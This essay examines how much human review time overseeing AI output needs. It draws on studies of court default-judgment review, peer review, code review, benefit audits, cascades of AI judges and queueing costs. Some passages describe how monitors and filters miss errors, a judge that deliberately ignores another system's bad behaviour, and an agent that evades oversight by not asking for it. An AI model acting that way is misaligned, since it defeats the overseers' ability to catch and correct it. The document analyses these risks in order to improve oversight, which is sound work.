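*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that radiologists in Norway spend a median of 25 seconds on each reading of a screening mammogram, and that two radiologists read every examination. A randomised trial in Sweden tested whether AI could replace some of the readings done by radiologists. In early results from about 80,000 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with two radiologists and no AI, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Radiologists in the AI group had 44.3% less reading to do, and false positives were equally common in both groups. The difference in cancers found fell just short of statistical significance, but there was no sign that saving time had made screening worse.

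### Court files in ten minutes

In the United States, a court can order a person who never responds to a debt lawsuit to pay by default. The court is supposed to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, which receives as many as 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year in debt collection cases, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% asked for too much money and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected. Of 92 cases drawn from all requests for default judgment, six had a defect serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none of them.

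The researchers then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases averaging about 55 pages. The students had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued within the four-year limit. In half of the reviews, students could see an AI system's recommendation on every requirement, with supporting quotations or tables from the file.

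With AI help, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and the time per requirement fell by 25.9%, or 12.8 seconds.

| 204 reviews in each group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 5.8 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Average accuracy per requirement | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| Unmet requirements caught, out of 89 | about 67 | about 75 |
| Met requirements wrongly rejected | about 145 | about 75 |

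Greater accuracy therefore does not have to take more time. Most of the improvement came from students raising fewer false alarms, though they also caught more defects. Six of the eight extra defects they caught concerned one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more in the judgment than in the original complaint. On each of the other requirements, the number caught changed by at most two.

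Students saved the most time when they had to search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. Citations helped less with the chain of title, the record of who had owned the debt, because students still had to work out how the documents fitted together.

It's less clear how much the students added to the AI's work. The AI alone was right about 92.7% of the time, one percentage point less than the students who used it, and this difference was not statistically significant. The students caught most of the AI's errors but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. This might satisfy an organisation that wants the best average result, but one that employs reviewers to catch AI errors would need to know how many they miss, and this AI made too few errors for a precise estimate.

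The experiment did not vary the time limit. Unaided students used less than six of their ten minutes on average, so a longer limit would probably have made little difference to most of them. The assistants who prepared the answer key took 14.1 minutes per case and still disagreed often enough that Worledge and colleagues collected three opinions on each case and used the majority. The students spent longer than the court and caught defects it had missed, but they also had a checklist the court did not use, so the extra time may not be the reason.

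When the ten minutes ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Under that rule, in a real review with a deadline, a long or confusing submission could be approved because the reviewer ran out of time. Counting unfinished requirements as failures would prevent this but would also send back more work that was acceptable.

### Hours spent on a scientific paper

Studies of medical journals suggest that the benefit of spending longer on a peer review levels off after a few hours. Black and colleagues reported in 1998 that reviews for the British Medical Journal were better the longer the referee had spent on them, up to about three hours. Referees choose how long to spend, so this correlation may partly reflect that conscientious referees take longer.

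In a later trial at the journal, one randomly chosen group of referees learned that their signed reviews might appear on its website. On average, they spent 25 minutes longer on their reviews than the other group, but editors and authors rated the reviews no better. Perhaps they used the extra time to word criticisms politely instead of looking for more problems.

Knowledge seems to help more. Another trial at the journal gave referees papers with nine planted major errors. Untrained referees caught 2.1 on average, while referees with either of two kinds of training caught about three. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports average review times of 108.5 minutes without training and 116.9 with it, not a significant difference. Trained referees thus caught at least 40% more errors in about the same time. But even they missed two thirds of the errors, and their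 advantage had disappeared six months later.

A second referee can find problems that the first would miss even with more time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, one human referee raised 25.8% of the points that another had raised. If referees work independently and every point is equally easy to notice, each one notices about a quarter of all the points that could be raised. By the same formula as for repeated attempts in RE-Bench, two referees would together notice 45% of them, three 59% and ten 95%. But some problems are much harder to spot than others, so ten referees would probably find less than 95%. Some of their points would also be mistaken or trivial.

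Kim and colleagues mainly asked whether AI systems can referee papers. In their May 2026 study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms made by human referees and three AI systems. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the highest-rated human referee of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two systems, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, were about level with that referee. All three models are now out of date.

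The human referees, however, raised 8.8 points per review on average, while the AI systems, which were limited to five, raised 4.2. If the combined scores are treated as the share of criticisms that are good, an AI review of average length with GPT-5.2's score contains about 2.5 good points, and a human review of average length with the best referee's score contains about 4.2. The limit also encourages a reviewer to leave out weaker points, which raises the score.

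AI reviewers can examine material that referees rarely have time for. Three quarters of the papers came with computer code, sometimes thousands of files. In one physics paper, an AI reviewer found that the code for solving a central equation had no protection against inputs that make the calculation unstable. The reviewer then ran the code on such an input and got an error. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms were unlike any that a human referee had raised.

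Yet the AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than the best human referees. They often lost track of details across long papers and supplements, misunderstood a subfield's customs or exaggerated minor problems. Kim and colleagues also found that when they compared criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs overlapped, compared with 3% for two human referees. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore add fewer new points than its size suggests.

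Scientists who knew the subfield spent 469 hours judging these criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. They could spread the reading time for each paper over some 36 criticisms. Someone checking a single AI review would have to read the paper to judge only four or five, which in many cases may take as long as refereeing it.

More time does not settle disagreements about standards either. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If overseers disagree this much about what is acceptable, one who takes longer to review may only become more confident in a verdict that another would still reverse.

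### Reviewing code

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed several hundred programs written by developers on a training course. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after allowing for the developers' ability. Developers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of its defects.

At that speed, a 1,000-line change takes five hours to review, and nearly half of its defects may remain. An AI agent can write that much code in minutes. The developers in this study were reviewing their own programs, so they already knew what each part was meant to do. A person reviewing an agent's code has to work that out first, though they may notice mistakes that the author would overlook.

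AI-written code appears to strain reviewers. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes, while review times rose by 91%. Review times of this kind usually include waiting, so the rise may reflect longer queues rather than closer reading. The figures also don't measure how many defects the reviewers found.

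Automated tests save reading time for some code, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. The maintainer who rejected some of the agents' NanoGPT changes relied on knowledge of the project that a newcomer could not gain just by reading the same changes more slowly.

### Two years of review and 60 hours of AI work

These reviewers were all looking for flaws that somebody else had already found or could confirm. The strongest evidence against the idea that people catch up given enough time comes from a previously unknown flaw in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the flaw.

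*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. For example, if breaking a scheme should take $2^{128}$ steps, halving its strength reduces this to $2^{64}$, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). It was not yet in use.

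Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more productive the AI was. The experts had other work, there is no count of the hours they spent on HAWK, and the model had a human collaborator. People might also have found the attack if they had had more years. But for an overseer with a deadline, a review that would succeed only after the deadline is not much better than one that fails, and two years is already far longer than anyone could spend on most AI output.

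The case would be more worrying if an AI system had designed HAWK and knowingly kept quiet about the weakness. The same two years of review would probably have ended in approval. The claim that a scheme is secure, like the claim that a program has no backdoor, is especially hard to check because it rules out every possible attack. Reviewers can spend longer looking, but they cannot tell when they have looked in all the right places.

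Once the model had found the attack, people could evaluate it quickly enough for the designers to act within a day. A mathematical proof can similarly help human checkers, because it sets out the steps they need to examine. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

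The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about data that a computer has to read piece by piece. It means that on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer such questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. Experts had failed to prove this for years, but they needed at most weeks to follow the AI's proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote that same month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

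They also had help from Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Lean had certified the proof, so nobody had to search thousands of steps for a gap. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which usually means reading a few definitions instead of the whole argument. An overseer who only needs to decide whether to accept the theorem can skip the longer work of understanding why it is true. Medical advice, legal judgments and most software have no such certificate, so their reviewers still have to decide for themselves when they have checked enough.

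## What extra human time costs and where to spend it

Reviewers who cannot tell when they have checked enough still have to stop at some point, and the longer they spend on one output, the less time they have for others. How long they should take depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how many more errors a longer review catches, what reviewers cost and how much damage a missed error does.

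### A cost model for review

Suppose reviewers spend $t$ minutes on each of $N$ outputs. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $d(t)$ the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches in $t$ minutes, $w$ the cost of a reviewer's minute and $L$ the loss from each false positive. The total cost is

$$N\,[\,w\,t + e\,(1 - d(t))\,L\,].$$

The first term is the cost of labour and the second is the damage from errors that get through. The model leaves out the cost of rejecting good work.

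In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers cost $1 a minute. They catch 50% of the wrong outputs they review if they spend 5 minutes on each output, and 80% if they spend 20 minutes.

| Plan (invented) | Review minutes | Errors caught | Labour cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs for 5 minutes | 5,000 | 25 | $200 |
| A random 250 for 20 minutes | 5,000 | 10 | $500 |
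| 250 chosen by a filter for 20 minutes | 5,000 | 32 | $156 |
| All 1,000 for 20 minutes | 20,000 | 40 | $500 |

Long reviews of a random quarter of the outputs catch few errors because reviewers never open most of the wrong outputs. The filter in the table flags 80% of the wrong outputs, so reviewers see 40 of them and catch 32. If the filter flagged 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), reviewers would catch only as many as they do in brief reviews of every output, and with a worse filter they would catch fewer.

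Giving every output 20 minutes instead of 5 catches 15 more errors for another $15,000, or $1,000 each. In general, lengthening every review from $t_1$ to $t_2$ minutes pays only if

$$L > \frac{w\,(t_2 - t_1)}{e\,(d(t_2) - d(t_1))}.$$

If only 5 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, each additional error caught would cost $10,000. So as an AI system makes fewer mistakes, longer reviews become harder to justify, unless the remaining mistakes do more damage.

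Reviewers may also miss some errors no matter how long they look. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) assumes that some errors survive any amount of review, and that each extra minute removes a fixed fraction of the remaining errors a reviewer can find. If reviewers catch 50% of errors in 5 minutes and 80% in 20, a curve of this shape levels off at about 82%. Unlimited time beyond 20 minutes would then add less than two percentage points.

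### How long to check a draft

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best checking time when there is no such limit. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer needs $\kappa$ minutes on average to find it. Repairing an error takes $R$ minutes, and missing one costs $c$ minutes later. If a share $q$ of drafts is wrong, the reviewer should check each for

$$\kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger} \text{ minutes, where } q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}.$$

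When $q$ is below $q^\dagger$, checking costs more than it saves.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes ten hours, which makes $q^\dagger$ about 0.85%. An error rate of 5% then justifies about 9 minutes of checking. Even if half of all drafts were wrong, 20 minutes would be enough.

In this model, a better AI system saves time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error. The reviewer checks less as the system improves, so the share stays at about 0.85% and falls only once the system is reliable enough to need no checking.

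Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A reviewer who believes the system makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but adds 33.5 minutes to the total once someone has dealt with the missed errors. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested how too much trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs with nine figures each. The reviewer could look up the source of each figure, and 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told it the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. People might behave differently, but a wrong estimate of reliability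 could undo the benefit of extra time.

Finding out that a system needs no checking also takes a lot of time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, an organisation would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. At 20 minutes each, that is about 117 hours, and the organisation may have to start again when the developer changes the system.

Thorough review also limits how much time AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If an expert reviewed every output, even an AI that instantly produced perfect work would make the process only about 3.7 times as fast.

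Lijo's formula assumes that reviewers know how often the system is wrong, how much harm an error causes, and that they will find the error if they search long enough. Someone overseeing a more capable system may know none of this.

### Reviewing benefit payments

The cost of filtering has been easier to study in public administration, where auditors have recorded which cases were wrong. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used audit records to simulate three ways of reviewing cases before payment.

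In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff search those at the top. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. In combined review, staff first check the AI's flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below 6%, risk-based review 25, and AI-based review 19. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

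Much of that difference comes from the simulation's assumptions. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80% of flags are right, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they check, so each correction takes 7.8 minutes, or about $5 at the assumed $40 an hour. Searching one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time when there is an error. If one in ten parts searched contained an error, each correction would take 200 minutes and cost about $133. Combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but nobody has shown that a language model can flag real SNAP errors this reliably.

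The simulated AI also can't detect some kinds of errors. It can detect that a caseworker mistyped a wage from a payslip, but not that an applicant has an undisclosed job. In California, flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6%. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of errors the AI could detect while the rate was still too high, and only ordinary searches could reduce it further.

Flags can also draw attention away from other errors in the same case. In Washington, D.C., combined review removed 55% of the value of the errors, short of the 57% it needed to remove. It failed partly because staff did not search the rest of a case once they had checked its flags.

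### Cheap AI judges backed by people

Google DeepMind's safety plan uses a similar division of labour. Shah and colleagues expect that even if people, with AI help, can decide whether any single action is acceptable, doing so for every action will take too many resources. They propose that less resource-intensive AI judges handle most actions and escalate uncertain cases to more intensive oversight. These judges will usually be weaker than the system they oversee, so they must be able to detect cases they can't judge reliably.

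Shah and colleagues also suggest arranging judges in a cascade. A filter that is cheap to run flags anything that might be harmful, including many harmless actions, and more expensive judges then examine those actions. Without the later stages, false alarms could overwhelm the people at the end. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

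Suppose that 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a filter flags 80 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. At 20 minutes per flag, people would need about 3,360 hours to review them all. If a second AI judge dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the harmful actions, the review would take only about 190 hours. But each stage misses some harmful actions. If people recognise 80% of those they see, they catch 64 with the filter alone and about 58 with the judge added.

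Such a filter is hard to test if it misses the same errors that people miss. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose that neither the filter nor the reviewers can recognise ten of the 50 errors. An organisation that judges the filter by the errors its reviewers know about will count only 40 and conclude that the filter caught them all. Longer reviews of the outputs it passed would seem to confirm this, because the reviewers would still not recognise the other ten.

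If people can recognise some of the errors that the filter misses, the organisation should spend a little time on the outputs the filter passed. With the detection curve that levels off at 82%, reviewers could give each flagged output 15 minutes instead of 20 and spend 100 seconds on each of the rest. They would catch about 33 errors instead of 32 in the same total time, and would begin to learn what the filter misses.

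Shah and colleagues suggest testing judges with artificial failures, made by changing real outputs so slightly that the judge cannot tell they are tests. These tests would also help expose a judge that deliberately ignores another system's bad behaviour. But people can plant only the kinds of errors they can think of, so the tests might miss a blind spot that people and the judge share.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far human and AI errors overlap. Its 416 participants made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. In 12.7% of cases, the majority was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have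 scored 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, models and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, those rules averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the better of the two sources. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

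Any plan that sends only uncertain cases to people therefore lets confidently wrong answers escape scrutiny, just as the rule that Rastogi and colleagues tested did.

### Growing volumes and limited reviewers

Even good filtering may not be enough if outputs grow faster than the number of people who can judge them. Submissions to scientific publishers, for example, are growing quickly. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to over 4.2 million in 2025, while those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million.

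The preprint server arXiv received 284,486 submissions in 2025, about 14% more than the year before. Its moderators screen papers but do not referee them, and it now limits each author to two new papers a month. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that AI tools in theoretical computer science (TCS) increasingly produce work as good as papers at major conferences, with almost no human help.

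The supply of reviewers has not kept up with demand. Achim cites data from a major submission system showing that invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If invitations had exactly doubled as the share fell, the number of acceptances would hardly have changed.

Conferences are trying submission limits and AI reviews. ICLR, a machine learning conference, plans to limit submissions from author groups that include no reviewer. Last year, it rejected a quarter of these papers without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though many were excellent. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, will give every 2027 submission an AI review that looks for factual errors.

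AI can also make filters less informative by making work easier to produce. In Achim's model, editors use a paper's ambition as a sign of its quality, because ambitious work is harder for weaker researchers to produce. As AI makes it easier for them, reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. Reviewing then achieves less, so people volunteer to do less of it. This is a theoretical result, but an overseer who relies on clear writing or thorough documentation to decide what needs a closer look could face the same problem.

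A team of fixed size can respond by spending less time on each output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Having the same people review everything can also make oversight worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of a coding agent's actions who is reliable for the first 25 reviews and less reliable with each one after that. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a filter sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue, so the best share to review could be quite different for a real team.

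### The cost of delay

Longer reviews also delay every output waiting behind them. If outputs arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot m,$$

where $m$ is the average length of a review, $\rho$ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, and $v$ measures how much review times vary. If all reviews take equally long, $v$ is 0. Suppose one reviewer receives nine outputs an hour.

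| Minutes per review (invented) | Time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 7.5 minutes |
| 6 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 6.5 | 97.5% | About 2 hours |
| 7 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

One extra minute per review more than triples the wait, and two extra minutes make the queue impossible to clear. A team near capacity therefore has to hire people or reduce the number of outputs before it can extend reviews even slightly.

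Bartolucci and Vivo apply this formula to AI-assisted work and show that poor review can cause delays too. In one of their examples, AI reduces the average human time per task from an hour to 51 minutes, but 15% of tasks come back later because a reviewer missed an error. These occasional long repairs hold up the other tasks. AI makes waits longer unless the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

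They also find that it makes sense for a busy reviewer to check only riskier drafts, because each check delays more work. In another example, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, so the reviewer raises the threshold for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Scrutiny therefore falls when there are more errors to find.

Making an AI system wait for approval prevents this kind of shortcut, but the system then needs a rule for when no reviewer is free. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the wait for a reviewer with the time in which people can still undo an action. If the wait is longer, asking for review after the action has started is too late, so SARC blocks any action that nobody can review in time. The software in the court experiment by Worledge and colleagues instead approved whatever the reviewer had not finished.

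Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, which needs a different action, not just a pause. They suggest handing control to a less capable but more trusted system, though it may not be able to handle a situation the stronger one created.

Another option is to let the agent decide when to ask for oversight. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) penalizes the agent for asking and the human for overseeing. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near danger and act alone elsewhere, and it never entered the lava. The simulated overseer did not know the agent's goal and picked a safe move at random, so even a limited overseer can help if the agent asks at the right time. But this overseer could intervene only when asked, so a deceptive agent could avoid oversight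 by not asking.

### Training and live oversight

Delay matters much less during training, when developers can reuse a judgment many times. Suppose experts paid $60 an hour spend an hour on each of 1,000 answers, and developers use the results to train an AI judge that scores ten million outputs. The experts cost $60,000, or 0.6 cents per output. At the same rate, spending five minutes reviewing each output would cost $50 million. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to train a language model to follow instructions well, which suggests that a small set of good judgments can have a large effect on training.

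Reuse also multiplies mistakes. If the experts consistently approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the AI judge will probably reward it millions of times. Extra time is therefore most valuable for the judgments that most influence training, especially if it lets experts correct one another.

Developers can also get more from each expert hour by asking for written corrections or feedback on each step, which record more of the expert's thinking than a verdict does. Shah and colleagues note that a choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, even if the expert thought about it for days. Choosing which items experts label can also save time. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) reports simulations in which concentrating human labels where the AI's answers needed the most correction matched the accuracy of spreading them evenly, with 18% to 23% fewer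 labels.

An AI judge also doesn't need to be as reliable in training as in live use. Shah and colleagues argue that a judge that flags a bad behaviour only half of the time is probably still enough to train the system out of it. In live use, a single missed action may do irreversible harm. Live oversight also has to catch rare failures in situations that training did not cover, where an AI judge trained on earlier cases is least reliable.

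### Comparing ways to spend the time

Most of the designs below can work together, but they use reviewers' time differently.

| Design | Main cost | Evidence in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of rounds before a verdict | Extra rounds for judges who were already right | Some judges in human debates stopped too early | An extra round may add nothing new |
| Escalation of uncertain cases | False alarms | Simulated benefit reviews cost far less with AI flags | Confident errors never reach a person |
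| Slow audits of a random sample | Many hours for each error found | An unhurried pathologist found far more cancers | Small samples miss rare errors |
| Making the system wait | Delay, and staff who must be available | Odds chess against Leela, where only the human used the extra time | Doing nothing can be harmful |
| AI help for the reviewer | Building and testing the helper | Law students were faster and more accurate with it | People correct fewer of the AI's errors |

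Requiring a minimum number of rounds takes little time when each exchange is short, but most of the extra rounds don't correct a verdict. If a quarter of the 154 human debates that Michael and colleagues ran had ended after one round, requiring a second would have added about 38 rounds and corrected at most about six verdicts. The rule would take less time if judges had to continue only when nobody had yet answered the argument that persuaded them.

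Escalation has some support beyond the benefit simulation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more bad behaviour than having them oversee everything, at the same false alarm rate of 1%. Escalation works best when its trigger doesn't depend on the system's own confidence. For example, an organisation could escalate every action that would be hard to undo.

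Random audits are an inefficient way to catch errors, but they are one of the few ways to discover what a filter misses. A small audit can give false reassurance. If the filter in the 1,000-output example passes 750 outputs, ten of them wrong, a random sample of 50 of those 750 will contain no errors about half of the time. Reviewing that sample at 20 minutes per output would take nearly 17 hours.

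The evidence on AI help is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code, found more bugs than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Shi and colleagues found that people who saw three possible answers from an AI were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. They did not assign people to these groups at random, so other differences may have contributed. Working longer did not consistently improve accuracy.

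The kind of help an overseer gets seems to matter. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the AI's verdict. With this help, an overseer can spend extra time weighing the evidence instead of deciding whether to trust a conclusion.
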